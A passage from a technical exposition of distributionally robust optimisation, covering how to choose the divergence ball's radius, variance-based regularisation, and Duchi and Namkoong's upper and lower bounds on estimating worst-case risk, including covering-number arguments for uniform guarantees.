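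Both results are about the population. On a fixed training sample of n observations, once α is below 1/n, CVaR training minimises the largest single loss. In mean estimation, the estimate is then the centre of the smallest ball containing all the observations, which is not generally the centre of the smallest ball containing the groups. A modeller can approach the minimax solution only by letting the sample grow as α falls.

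### Fixed and shrinking radii

Many papers on DRO use a radius of the form ρ/n, which shrinks as the sample grows. They assume the population stays the same and the only uncertainty comes from the finite sample. Duchi and Namkoong instead keep the radius fixed at ρ to guard against a later shift in the population.

With a shrinking radius, robust training becomes a way of penalising variance. Let z_i be the loss on example i, with sample mean z̄ and sample variance s², and write each weight as q_i = 1/n + u_i. The u_i sum to 0, and a chi-square radius of ρ/n requires Σu_i² ≤ 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

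Σ q_i z_i = z̄ + Σ u_i(z_i − z̄) ≤ z̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

Equality holds when u_i is proportional to z_i − z̄, unless this would make some weight negative. A weight can be negative only if its loss is more than s√(n/(2ρ)) below the mean. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 3, that distance is about 13 standard deviations, so the formula is nearly always exact.

Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, make this precise for losses in an interval of length M. The robust objective is never above the formula and at most 2Mρ/n below it. If the loss has positive variance and n is large enough, the two are equal except with a probability that falls exponentially in n. This is useful because the robust objective is convex in θ when the loss is, whereas a direct penalty on the standard deviation is generally not.

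Their main result concerns the average loss on P of the trained model θ̂. For linear models with losses between 0 and M, with high probability,

E_P[ℓ(θ̂; Z)] ≤ min over θ of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] + 2√(2ρ Var_P(ℓ(θ; Z))/n) } + 11Mρ/n.

If some model has a low average loss and a low variance, the error is close to order 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. The bound holds for all models at once only if ρ grows roughly in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of parameters.

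They construct an example in which this method beats ERM. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely and 0 rare, with probability about 1/√n for sample size n. The loss is |θ − Z| − |Z|, so θ = 0 is best and has zero loss on every data point. ERM chooses the sample median, which is −1 or 1 if either value makes up more than half the sample. For n ≥ 20, ERM therefore has an excess loss of at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. The robust estimator's excess loss is at most 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n, because the variance penalty favours θ = 0. They describe the example as specially constructed, and it does not test performance under a distribution shift.

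### A radius as a confidence level

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) also uses empirical likelihood to give the shrinking radius an exact statistical meaning. Empirical likelihood, a method due to Art Owen, builds confidence intervals by reweighting a sample. To decide whether a value m is plausible for the population mean, we find the reweighting of the sample that has mean m and the smallest divergence from equal weights. We reject m if this divergence is too large. When m is the true mean, the scaled divergence has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which we use to set the threshold.

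Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extend this from means to the lowest average loss that any model in a class can achieve on P. The upper end of their confidence interval is the minimum of the robust objective. For one-sided 95% confidence, the chi-square radius in the convention used here is about 1.35/n, and the bound for a fixed model becomes

mean loss + 1.645 · standard deviation/√n,

the familiar normal approximation. The coverage is exact in the limit of large samples, under regularity conditions that include a unique best model for the two-sided interval. They also prove versions for dependent data, such as observations from a rapidly mixing Markov chain.

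This ball only needs to contain a distribution with the same mean loss as P, which is a single constraint and explains the single degree of freedom. It need not contain P itself, and cannot if the population is continuous, because it holds only reweightings of the sample. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) also notes that a ball can give the intended guarantee even if it has zero probability of covering the population. It derives the exact coverage probability of relative-entropy balls at every sample size, where earlier methods used limits or loose bounds.

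The ball must be much larger if it has to cover P itself. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) follows Ben-Tal and colleagues in treating the ball as a confidence set for the probabilities of all m possible outcomes, so it uses a chi-square quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 outcomes, the 95% quantile is about 123, compared with 2.7 for the one-sided bound on a mean loss, so the radius is about 45 times as large.

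Neither choice protects against a substantial shift when the sample is large. With 1,000 examples, the radius for one-sided 95% confidence is 0.00135, which allows a 10% group to grow to only 11.6%. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 10.5%. A fixed radius of 4.5 allows the same group to become the whole population at any sample size. A 95% confidence level therefore gives no reason to believe that the ball contains the population the model will be used on.

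### Choosing k and ρ with validation groups

Duchi and Namkoong describe a general theory for choosing f and ρ as an important open question. They offer two heuristics instead, both of which use differences within the available data as a proxy for future shifts. The usual method of tuning on a random held-out sample would not work here, because it compares models by their average loss on P, which ERM already tries to minimise, and so tends to favour little or no robustness.

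One heuristic is to sort the examples by the outcome Y and split them into five groups of equal size. The modeller holds out 20% of each group and combines the rest into a training set. She trains a model for each candidate pair (k, ρ), computes each model's loss on each of the five held-out sets, and chooses the pair whose worst loss is lowest.

The alternative needs a small extra sample from a group known to be harder than average. The modeller trains only on the main data, as before, and chooses the pair with the lowest loss on the extra sample. This sample doesn't have to come from the group that will matter most.

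The paper tests the heuristics on simulated regressions with two inputs and 1,000 training examples. In one simulation, a hidden minority made up 10% of the data and was meant to have different coefficients from the majority, though the paper prints the same coefficients for both groups, apparently by mistake. The heuristic that splits the data by outcome selected a model with a lower minority loss than ERM and only a slightly higher average loss.

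The other simulation had a continuum of groups, indexed by G between 0 and 1, whose coefficients changed gradually with G. The aim was a low loss at G = 0. Choosing k and ρ using an extra sample of 100 observations from G = 0.5 gave a model that performed well at G = 0 with little increase in average loss. Splitting by outcome also balanced the loss at G = 0 against the average loss, but the paper describes it as somewhat conservative.

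This is encouraging but limited evidence. The paper describes the group at G = 0 as rare, and no training example has G exactly 0, but the density used puts about 7% of the examples below G = 0.1, so the training data included many people very similar to the target group. The extra sample also came from the middle of a smooth range, so a model that did better there could be expected to do better at the end of the range. A hidden group that differs from the rest in some unrelated way would be a harder test.

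Splitting by outcome also misses problems that don't vary with Y. If a minority and a majority have the same distribution of outcomes, each of the five groups contains the same mix of the two. With noisy labels, even the correct model does worse at the extremes, because the highest outcomes tend to have the largest positive noise. The rule might then reject the correct model in favour of one that fits this noise.

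Duchi and Namkoong state that the method formally protects only against shifts inside the ball finally chosen. Choosing that ball on the training data also loosens any bound, which must then account for all the candidates tried.

### Later methods for setting the radius

Recent papers set the radius from data in several ways, most of which use information beyond a single sample from P. Such a sample cannot be used to determine how far the next population will be from P, since the same sample is compatible with no shift and with a large one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, likewise conclude that training data alone offer no principled criterion for choosing the radius.

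One analysis uses Wasserstein balls, which are defined by how far probability has to move between examples, and bounds the robust model's excess loss on a specific target population. One term in the bound shrinks as the ball grows and gets closer to the target, while another, the loss added by guarding against the worst case, grows with the radius. A modeller who knows the size of the shift from the training population to the target, but not its direction, can set the radius to that size, which makes the first term zero.

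The bound does not show that robust training will beat ERM. In the paper's worked example, the robust and ERM models are identical for every radius below 1. Apart from a term common to both methods, the ERM bound equals the size of the shift, while the robust bound equals the larger of the shift and the radius. No radius in that range improves on ERM, even when the modeller knows the shift exactly.

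If the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, the differences between them are direct evidence about likely shifts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) leaves out one source at a time, trains on the others and measures performance on the one left out. It then selects the strength of robustness with the best average performance. This resembles Duchi and Namkoong's validation groups, but it uses real sources and averages over them instead of taking the worst. The result is only informative if the next source differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.

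Past shifts can also help when the modeller has inputs from the new population but no labels. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 replication studies from 65 sites in the social sciences. They predicted the result at one site from data at another and checked how often their prediction intervals contained the actual estimate. Intervals that assumed no shift, or a shift in the inputs alone, missed too often. Worst-case intervals based on a KL ball covered the results when they calibrated the radius on the observed shifts, but these intervals were too wide because the real shifts rarely went in the worst direction.

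They also found a way to predict the part of the shift that the modeller cannot see. After suitable standardisation, the change in outcomes given the inputs was often no larger than the change in the inputs. Using the observed change as a limit for the unseen one gave much shorter intervals that still had valid coverage. They restrict this finding to settings like their replication projects, where sites try to follow the same procedure and differ for many small reasons. They don't expect it to hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

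When outcomes from the new setting are available, the modeller can measure the error directly. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use held-out outcomes to correct a forecast's probabilities and reshape a transport-based ball around it. Given a bound on the error of the correction, they derive a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. This radius shrinks as the correction improves. In experiments, they choose the radius that gives 90% coverage on validation batches. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a radius that changes with current conditions, aiming at a high quantile of the forecast error. Both methods use data about the shift to remove much of the uncertainty about it, so they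 can't be used when the new population is still unknown.

A radius large enough to contain the target can be larger than a valid bound requires. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) gives an example in which a policy evaluated in one set of markets is extended to a population with more people in the harder-hit ones. The chi-square divergence between the two populations is 0.080, so the theorem guarantees a valid bound on welfare at that radius or any larger one. But the bound is valid from 0.028, because the actual shift is less harmful than the worst shift of the same size. Finding this smaller value required knowing the target.

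In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) propose a method that needs no information about the target. They measure how quickly a model's worst-case loss rises as the radius increases from zero. For smooth f-divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. Training with a range of radii gives a curve of average loss against sensitivity, from which the modeller chooses an acceptable compromise. They criticise choosing the radius from a standard confidence level such as 95%, because there is no reason why this should lead to good performance on new data. They also object to tuning for average loss alone, since this ignores the reduced sensitivity that robust training is supposed to provide.

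In the two-group example with absolute loss, moving θ from −1 to 0 raises the average loss from 0.2 to 1 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0. The curve between these points is a straight line, so each reduction of 0.3 in the standard deviation comes with an increase of 0.4 in the average loss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely and how harmful she thinks a shift would be, and the curve doesn't measure either.

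## Estimating one model's worst-case loss from a sample

After choosing k and ρ, the modeller can compute a model's empirical worst-case risk from its losses on n examples. But the certificate depends on the worst-case risk over the population P, which can be far from the empirical value. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of examples has a true worst-case error rate of 0.31 over a chi-square ball of radius 4.5, which covers every subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the population. In a test on 100 examples, the classifier has a 37% chance of making no errors, in which case its empirical worst-case risk is 0. Over many tests of 100 examples each, the empirical worst-case risk averages 0.24.

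On average, the sample estimate is no higher than the true worst-case loss, for any loss and any order k. In the dual formula, the norm of the losses above η is the root of an average. Because the root is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the root of a sample average is, on average, no higher than the root of the true average. Minimising over η on the sample can only lower the estimate further. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* deals with the same bias inside mini-batches. This bias adds to the error from random fluctuation and is absent when estimating an ordinary average loss.

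### The bound for a fixed model

Duchi and Namkoong bound the total error in their Theorem 2. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and M, and write r_n = n^{−1/max(k*, 2)}. For a fixed model θ, any t > 0 and any n of at least max(k, 3), the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^{−t}:

|R_k(θ; P̂_n) − R_k(θ; P)| ≤ 10 r_n c_k² M · max(c_k/(c_k − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)).

As before, c_k = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^{1/k}. The theorem also assumes M ≥ 1, which a change of units can always ensure. Adding the right-hand side to the empirical worst-case risk gives an upper bound on the true worst-case risk, and therefore on the model's expected loss for every population in the ball.

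Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks like n^{−1/2} when k is 2 or more, as it does for an ordinary average. When k is below 2, it shrinks more slowly, like n^{−1/k*}. The bound assumes nothing about P beyond the limit M on the loss, and it doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model.

The bound assumes that θ is fixed, meaning that the modeller chose it without looking at the n examples. For a trained model, the n examples must therefore be a separate test sample. If the model was trained on the same examples, the bound has to hold for all candidate models at once, and proving that takes a further argument about the size of the model class.

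### From one value of η to the minimum

For a given η, the dual objective is

g(η; P) = c_k (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+^{k*}])^{1/k*} + η,

and the worst-case risk is its minimum over η. The proof first compares g(η; P̂_n) with g(η; P) at a single η chosen before seeing the data, and then extends the comparison to all relevant values of η.

Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, and v_i = (ℓ_i − η)_+ its excess over η. The sample enters g through the norm ((1/n) Σ v_i^{k*})^{1/k*}. Suppose the losses change by d_1, …, d_n. Each v_i changes by at most |d_i|, so by the triangle inequality the norm changes by at most ((1/n) Σ |d_i|^{k*})^{1/k*}. For k* ≥ 2, this is at most n^{−1/k*} √(Σ d_i²), because the k*-norm of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length. For k* < 2, it is at most n^{−1/2} √(Σ d_i²), because power means increase with the exponent. In both cases the norm changes by at most r_n times the Euclidean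 distance that the losses move, so it is Lipschitz in the data with constant r_n.

The slow rate for low k already appears at this step, because a single rare loss can have a large effect on the estimate. If one example has excess loss v and the rest have none, that example adds v/n to an ordinary average but makes the norm equal to v/n^{1/k*}. With 10,000 examples, it adds 0.0001v to the average, while the norm is 0.01v at k = 2 and 0.046v at k = 1.5.

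Next comes a concentration inequality, which limits how far a function of random data strays from its mean. The norm is a convex function of the losses, the losses are independent, and each lies in an interval of length M. A standard result for convex Lipschitz functions then gives

|g(η; P̂_n) − E[g(η; P̂_n)]| ≤ √(2t) c_k M r_n

with probability at least 1 − 2e^{−t}. Convexity is essential here. The simpler bounded-differences inequality considers only how far each example can move the result on its own. At k = 2 this distance is of order 1/√n for each of the n examples, and the resulting error bound does not shrink at all as n grows.

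It remains to bound the bias, the gap between the mean of g(η; P̂_n) and g(η; P). Duchi and Namkoong do this with a variational formula for the norm, but a shorter argument gives the same order. Let B be the largest possible excess loss, m the population mean of v^{k*}, and S its sample average. Since v^{2k*} ≤ B^{k*} v^{k*}, the variance of S is at most B^{k*}m/n. Concavity of the root gives

|S^{1/k*} − m^{1/k*}| ≤ |S − m| / m^{1−1/k*},

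so the expected difference is at most B^{k*/2} m^{1/k*−1/2} / √n. For k* ≤ 2, the power of m is not negative, and putting in the largest possible m, which is B^{k*}, gives B/√n. For k* > 2 the expression grows as m falls, but it stays below B n^{−1/k*} as long as m ≥ B^{k*}/n. If m is smaller than that, the true norm m^{1/k*} is itself below B n^{−1/k*}, and the bias cannot exceed the quantity being estimated. The norm's bias is thus at most B r_n in every case, and that of g at most c_k B r_n.

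These bounds hold at one η, whereas the η that minimises g(η; P̂_n) depends on the sample. Fortunately, only a limited range of η matters. At η = M no loss exceeds η, so g(M; P) = M, and above M the objective simply equals η. At η = −M/(c_k − 1), every excess loss is at least M/(c_k − 1), so the objective is at least

c_k M/(c_k − 1) − M/(c_k − 1) = M.

Since g is convex in η, its minimum lies between these two points. The argument works for both P and the sample, and it also shows that B is at most M c_k/(c_k − 1).

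In the last step, Duchi and Namkoong place a grid over this interval with points ε apart, where ε is the error bound at a single η, and apply the bound at every grid point. This multiplies the failure probability by the number of grid points, which is at most of order √n. Replacing t by t + 2 log n more than offsets this increase. Neither curve is steeper than 1 + c_k, so the gap between them grows by at most 2(1 + c_k)ε between grid points. The two curves are therefore within (2c_k + 3)ε of each other over the whole interval, and so are their minimum values.

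### The radius and the size of the bound

The bound in Theorem 2 depends on the radius ρ through c_k² · max(c_k/(c_k − 1), 2). For chi-square, c_2² is 1 + 2ρ, so the bound grows in proportion to 1 + 2ρ when ρ is above 1.5. The bound is smallest at ρ = 0.625 and tends to infinity as ρ falls to 0, because c_2/(c_2 − 1) is about 1/ρ for small ρ.

The table gives the bound at 95% confidence for a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1. It also gives the approximate 95% sampling error for the classifier that errs 1% of the time, calculated from the exact chi-square formula and the normal approximation to its observed error rate.

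| Radius ρ (k = 2) | Theorem 2 | Actual error for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.31 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.0006 |
| 0.625 | 0.41 | 0.0013 |
| 4.5 | 1.22 | 0.0031 |

At ρ = 4.5, the ingredients are c_2² = 10, max(c_2/(c_2 − 1), 2) = 2 and t = log 40 ≈ 3.69. The bound is then

200M (0.5 + √(3.69 + 2 log n)) / √n.

For a million examples, the bound is about 1.22M. This gives no information, because the true and empirical worst-case risks both lie between 0 and M and so can't differ by more than M. The bound becomes informative at about 1.5 million examples and is about 0.14M at a hundred million.

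The bound grows for large ρ partly because estimation does get harder, as a larger ball lets rarer losses determine the worst case. Its divergence for small ρ is an artifact, because the worst-case risk tends to the ordinary mean as ρ falls to 0, and by Hoeffding's inequality the sample mean estimates that to within 0.0014M at the same confidence and sample size. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) points out this failure and derives bounds for the 0–1 loss that approach the ordinary ones as ρ falls to 0.

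The proof gives a loose bound for small ρ because the interval for η extends down to −M/(c_k − 1), which is then far below zero. At such an η, the excess losses are very large but lie within M of each other. The bias of their norm is tiny because they vary little relative to their size. However, the proof bounds this bias by their size, M c_k/(c_k − 1), and also uses this number as the range in the concentration step, where M would be enough.

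Part of the growth for large ρ also comes from the proof. One factor of c_k in the theorem is the multiplier in the dual formula, but the other appears only because the grid is too coarse for such a steep curve. If the grid points are ε/(1 + c_k) apart, the movement between them adds 2ε, for a total of 3ε. The finer grid has more points, but their number affects the bound only through a logarithm. With this grid, the range M and the shorter bias argument, the same proof gives an error of about 0.06M for a million examples at ρ = 4.5. This bound is usable, unlike 1.22M, though it is still about eighteen times the classifier's actual error.

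### A large loss that the sample misses

Duchi and Namkoong prove in their Theorem 3 that no method of estimating the worst-case risk from n examples can avoid the slow rate for k below 2, including methods that do not reweight the sample. The proof compares two populations that one can seldom tell apart from a sample.

In the first population the loss is always 0, and so is the worst-case risk. In the second, the loss is M with probability 1/(4n) and 0 otherwise. A sample of n examples from the second population contains only zero losses with probability (1 − 1/(4n))^n, which is at least 3/4. The estimator then receives the same data as it would from the first population, so it must return the same number for both.

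Suppose n = 10,000 and the chi-square ball has radius 4.5. The large loss has probability 0.000025, and the worst shift in the ball raises this to 0.015. The worst-case risks of the two populations are therefore 0 and 0.015M. Any estimate from a sample of zeros is wrong by at least 0.0075M for one of the two populations. Their ordinary mean losses differ by only 0.000025M, so failing to observe the large loss would add little error to an estimate of the mean.

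For general k, the unseen loss raises the worst-case risk by an amount of order c_k M (1/(4n))^{1/k*}. This gives the rate n^{−1/k*}, which is slower than the usual n^{−1/2} when k* is above 2. Duchi and Namkoong explain that the difficulty arises because the worst-case risk depends on a high moment of the loss, and rare values that the sample may not contain can dominate that moment.

For k above 2, a second pair of populations gives a stronger limit. Let p_k = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^{−1/(k−1)}, the smallest proportion for which the ball contains every subpopulation of that size. If the loss is M with probability p_k or more, the worst-case risk is therefore M. Just below that probability, it falls by at least M/(k* p_k) per unit of probability. At k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, the threshold is 10% and the slope is 5M. A sample cannot reliably distinguish a probability slightly above p_k from one slightly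 below it if the gap is much less than √(p_k/n). The error is therefore at least of order n^{−1/2} for every k.

Combining the two arguments, Theorem 3 states that for any estimator and any sufficiently large n, there is a population with losses in {0, M} for which the expected error is at least the larger of

(M / (8k* p_k)) √(p_k(1 − p_k)/(8n)) and (M/8) β_k^{1/k} c_k (1/(4n))^{1/k*},

where β_k = (1 − c_k^{−k})/2. In the chi-square case with ρ = 4.5, the second expression is the larger, at about 0.13M/√n. For a million examples this is 0.00013M, which is thousands of times smaller than the upper bound of 1.22M. The two theorems thus agree on the rate in n, up to a logarithmic factor, but a modeller could not use them to work out how many examples she needs.

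### The cost of protecting against larger shifts

The table compares orders k, with ρ for each k just large enough that the ball contains every subpopulation making up at least 10% of the whole. The last column gives the worst-case risk of the population whose large loss has probability 1/(4n).

| Order k | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold | Effect of the rare loss at n = 10,000 |
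|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | n^{−1/2} | 4 times | 100 times | 0.002M |
| 2 | n^{−1/2} | 4 times | 100 times | 0.015M |
| 1.5 | n^{−1/3} | 8 times | 1,000 times | 0.050M |
| 4/3 | n^{−1/4} | 16 times | 10,000 times | 0.084M |

All four balls cover the same subpopulations, but a lower k magnifies very rare losses more, and estimating their effect takes far more data when k is below 2. This extra data requirement of robustness is separate from any drop in average accuracy. It is a reason to avoid a k below 2 unless the modeller is specifically concerned about extreme reweighting.

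The rate changes at k = 2 because two effects balance there. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show this for the 0–1 loss, where the worst-case risk depends only on the classifier's ordinary error rate p. A sample of n examples gives p to within about √(p/n), so rare errors have the smaller absolute uncertainty. The ball then amplifies any mistake in p by a factor of order 1 + (ρ/p)^{1/k}, which is largest for rare errors. When the second term of this factor dominates, the resulting error in the worst-case risk is of order

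ρ^{1/k} p^{1/2 − 1/k} / √n.

At k = 2, p drops out, so rare and common errors are about equally hard to deal with. When k > 2, the expression shrinks as p shrinks, so ordinary sampling noise at moderate error rates dominates. When k < 2, the expression grows as p shrinks, and the worst case is an error rate of about 1/n, where the sample may contain no errors. Setting p = 1/n gives ρ^{1/k} n^{−1/k*}, which is the slow rate again.

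The slow rate therefore describes the hardest population for each n, which changes as n grows. For a classifier with a fixed error rate (other than p_k, where the formula has a kink), the estimation error eventually shrinks like n^{−1/2} at every k > 1. If a classifier errs 1% of the time, quadrupling a sample of 10,000 roughly halves the estimation error even at k = 4/3. But the modeller doesn't know the error rate p in advance, and a guarantee for every population has to allow for losses too rare to appear in her sample.

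### Other divergences

Duchi and Namkoong prove their upper bound only for the Cressie–Read divergences with k above 1 and leave general f-divergences to later work. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, gives bounds that depend on how fast f grows, but also assumes bounded losses.

Li caps the likelihood ratio at some value A. Since f(L)/L increases with L, examples with ratios above A make up at most a share ρA/f(A) of the shifted population Q. Capping their ratios therefore lowers the worst-case risk by at most MρA/f(A). The cap also limits each example's influence, so standard concentration inequalities apply. A higher cap brings the capped risk closer to the true worst-case risk but makes it harder to estimate.

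For Cressie–Read divergences with k below 2, an error of ε requires a cap of order (ρM/ε)^{1/(k−1)}. The number of examples needed is about M/ε times the cap, or ρ^{1/(k−1)}(M/ε)^{k*}, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on k. Solving the rate in Theorem 2 for n gives the same result, but this argument doesn't use the norm in the dual formula.

With KL divergence, f(A)/A grows only like log A, so the cap and the sample size must both be exponentially large in ρM/ε. The KL ball that covers subpopulations down to 10% has radius 2.30. Within it, the probability of a loss can rise from about four in a trillion to 10%. A sample of a hundred billion examples would probably not contain that loss, but whether the worst-case risk is 0 or 0.1M depends on it. In the corresponding chi-square ball, a loss must already occur about once in 900 examples for its probability to rise to 10%.

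If f grows no faster than linearly, as with total variation distance, no sample size is enough for every population. A distribution Q in a total variation ball of radius ρ around P can raise the probability of an event by ρ, however rare the event is under P. But if Q must have a likelihood ratio with respect to P, it cannot raise a probability of exactly zero. Estimating the worst-case risk would then require distinguishing an impossible loss from a very rare one, and Li proves that every estimator fails to do this for some P. A sample size that works for every P becomes possible if the divergence is defined more widely, so that the ball includes distributions with outcomes that never occur under P.

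### Which dependence on the radius is right

For k ≤ 2, the upper bound in Theorem 2 is proportional to c_k² once ρ is large, whereas the lower bound in Theorem 3 is proportional to c_k. Here c_k = α^{−1/k*}, where α = p_k. To keep the error fixed while protecting smaller groups, n must grow at least like 1/α by the lower bound, so halving the size of the smallest group takes at least twice as much data. Theorem 2 guarantees the same error only if n grows like 1/α², up to a logarithmic factor, which means slightly more than four times as much data.

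Later results support the lower bound's dependence on α. For large ρ, Li's sample size is proportional to ρ^{1/(k−1)} up to logarithms, and so grows like 1/α. Aigner-Horev and colleagues find the same dependence for classifiers. The expected number of examples from a group of proportion α is nα. For a fixed order k, the accuracy of the estimate in the hardest case therefore depends mainly on how many examples the sample contains from the smallest group that the ball covers.

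### A ceiling from a classifier's test results

For a classifier, the modeller can get a much tighter upper bound without Theorem 2. The worst-case error rate never falls as the ordinary error rate rises, so any upper confidence limit on the ordinary rate gives an upper limit on the worst-case rate at the same confidence level.

Suppose that a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test examples. The one-sided 95% limit for its error rate is about 1.18%. In the chi-square ball of radius 4.5, the corresponding worst-case rate is

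0.0118 + √(9 × 0.0118 × 0.9882) ≈ 0.34,

compared with an estimate of 0.31 from the sample itself. For the same sample size and radius, the bound in Theorem 2 is about 10, even though no error rate can exceed 1.

A classifier with a perfect test score can still have a high worst-case error rate, because the sample may have missed rare errors. With no errors in 10,000 examples, the 95% upper limit on the ordinary error rate is about 0.03%, but the ceiling on the worst-case rate is 5.2% for the chi-square ball (k = 2) and 12% for the k = 1.5 ball that covers the same subpopulations. With no errors in a million examples, the ceilings fall to 0.5% and 2.4%. A hundred times as much data thus lowers the ceiling about tenfold at k = 2 but only about fivefold at k = 1.5.

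## Covering numbers and bounds that hold for every model in a class

The bound for a fixed model applies only if the modeller chose that model without looking at the sample. Robust training picks the model with the lowest empirical worst-case risk, which favours models that happen to do better on the sample than on the population. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each have a true error rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. On 100 examples, each classifier has a 0.6% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one makes none is 99.7%. Robust training would then choose a classifier whose empirical worst-case risk is 0 but whose true worst-case error rate over the chi-square ball of radius 4.5 is 0.70.

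A guarantee for the trained model has to hold for every population in the ball and for every model that training might produce. The worst-case risk already accounts for every population because it is a maximum over them. Duchi and Namkoong use covering numbers to prove separately that the guarantee holds for every model.

Theorem 2's bound for a single model fails with probability at most 2e^{−t}. For a finite list of J models, the probability that it fails for at least one of them is therefore at most 2Je^{−t}, by the union bound. Replacing t with t + log J restores the original confidence level. This raises the bound only slightly because t is under a square root. With a million examples, k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, going from one model to 1,000 raises the bound from 1.22M to 1.34M.

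Most classes contain infinitely many models, so the union bound doesn't apply to them directly. But models with nearly equal losses have nearly equal worst-case risks, so a finite list of models can represent the whole class.

### Covering a class of losses

Two models are within ε of each other in the sup norm if their losses differ by at most ε on every possible example. An ε-cover is a list of models such that every model in the class is within ε of one on the list. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list.

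For the absolute loss |θ − Z| with θ between −1 and 1, moving θ by 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.1, whatever Z is, so the ten models at −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 form a 0.1-cover. If θ and Z have d coordinates and the loss is the largest of the d absolute differences, a grid with ten values per coordinate gives a cover of 10^d models. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, which grows linearly in d.

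The proof relies on a simple fact about the worst-case risk. Suppose the losses of θ and θ′ differ by at most ε on every example. Then for every population Q in the ball,

E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ E_Q[ℓ(θ′; Z)] + ε ≤ R_k(θ′; P) + ε.

Since this holds for every Q, R_k(θ; P) is at most R_k(θ′; P) + ε. Swapping θ and θ′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two worst-case risks differ by at most ε. The factor c_k from the dual formula does not appear because a reweighting that averages to 1 cannot magnify a difference that is at most ε everywhere.

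The factor c_k does appear if the losses are close only on average. By Hölder's inequality, the worst-case risks differ by at most c_k times the L^{k*} norm of the difference in losses, (E_P[|ℓ(θ; Z) − ℓ(θ′; Z)|^{k*}])^{1/k*}. No smaller factor works in general. For example, when k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, c_2 is √10. If one model has zero loss everywhere and another has loss ε on exactly 10% of the population and zero elsewhere, the norm of the difference is ε/√10, or about 0.32ε, while the worst-case risks differ by ε.

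Another advantage of the sup norm is that models that are close in it are close on both the sample and the population. Models that are close only on average under P could still have very different losses on the n training examples.

### The uniform bound

Let

ε_t = r_n c_k² · max(c_k/(c_k − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)),

where r_n = n^{−1/max(k*, 2)}, so that the bound in Theorem 2 is 10Mε_t. Corollary 1 extends it to the whole class. If all losses lie between 0 and M, with M ≥ 1 and n ≥ max(k, 3), then with probability at least 1 − 2N(ε_t/3)e^{−t},

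|R_k(θ; P̂_n) − R_k(θ; P)| ≤ 30Mε_t for every θ in the class.

The proof starts from a smallest cover of the class, a list of N models such that every model in the class is within distance ε_t/3 of one of them. The list does not depend on the sample, so Theorem 2 applies to each model on it. By the union bound, all N models have an error of at most 10Mε_t with the stated probability. Replacing any other model θ with a listed model θ_i within ε_t/3 of it changes both the empirical and the true worst-case risk by at most ε_t/3.

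The total error is therefore at most 10Mε_t + 2ε_t/3, which is less than 11Mε_t. The constant 30 is larger than necessary, and would allow a much coarser cover at distance 10Mε_t, for which the three parts of the error are 10Mε_t each. The modeller needs only an upper limit on the number of models in the cover and never has to find them.

For some simple classes, no finite cover exists. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and each classifier predicts "yes" above a threshold θ and "no" below it. Two classifiers with different thresholds disagree on every input between those thresholds, where one has loss 0 and the other has loss 1. Any two distinct classifiers are therefore at distance 1 in the sup norm, so N(ε) is infinite for every ε below 1.

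Corollary 1 then gives no bound, although this class has a single parameter and is easy to learn. But for 0–1 losses, the worst-case error rate never falls as the ordinary error rate rises, so any standard uniform bound on error rates also gives a uniform bound on worst-case error rates.

### From the uniform bound to the robust estimator

Write Δ for the uniform bound 30Mε_t, θ̂ for the robust estimator and θ* for the model in the class with the lowest true worst-case risk. Then

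R_k(θ̂; P) ≤ R_k(θ̂; P̂_n) + Δ ≤ R_k(θ*; P̂_n) + Δ ≤ R_k(θ*; P) + 2Δ.

The middle inequality holds because θ̂ minimises the empirical worst-case risk, and the other two follow from the uniform bound. The result is Corollary 2, which states that, with the same probability as before, the robust estimator's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most 60Mε_t.

The first inequality is a certificate for any model in the class, however it was trained. The full chain is an optimality guarantee, so it depends on how closely the optimiser approaches the minimum. If training stops at a model whose empirical worst-case risk is τ above the minimum, the bound on the excess risk rises by τ.

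### How the bound grows with the number of parameters

Duchi and Namkoong work out the bound for losses that change smoothly with the parameters. Suppose θ has d coordinates, any two parameter vectors are at most D apart, and |ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ′; z)| ≤ G‖θ − θ′‖ for every example z. The constant G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Then

N(ε) ≤ (1 + DG/ε)^d.

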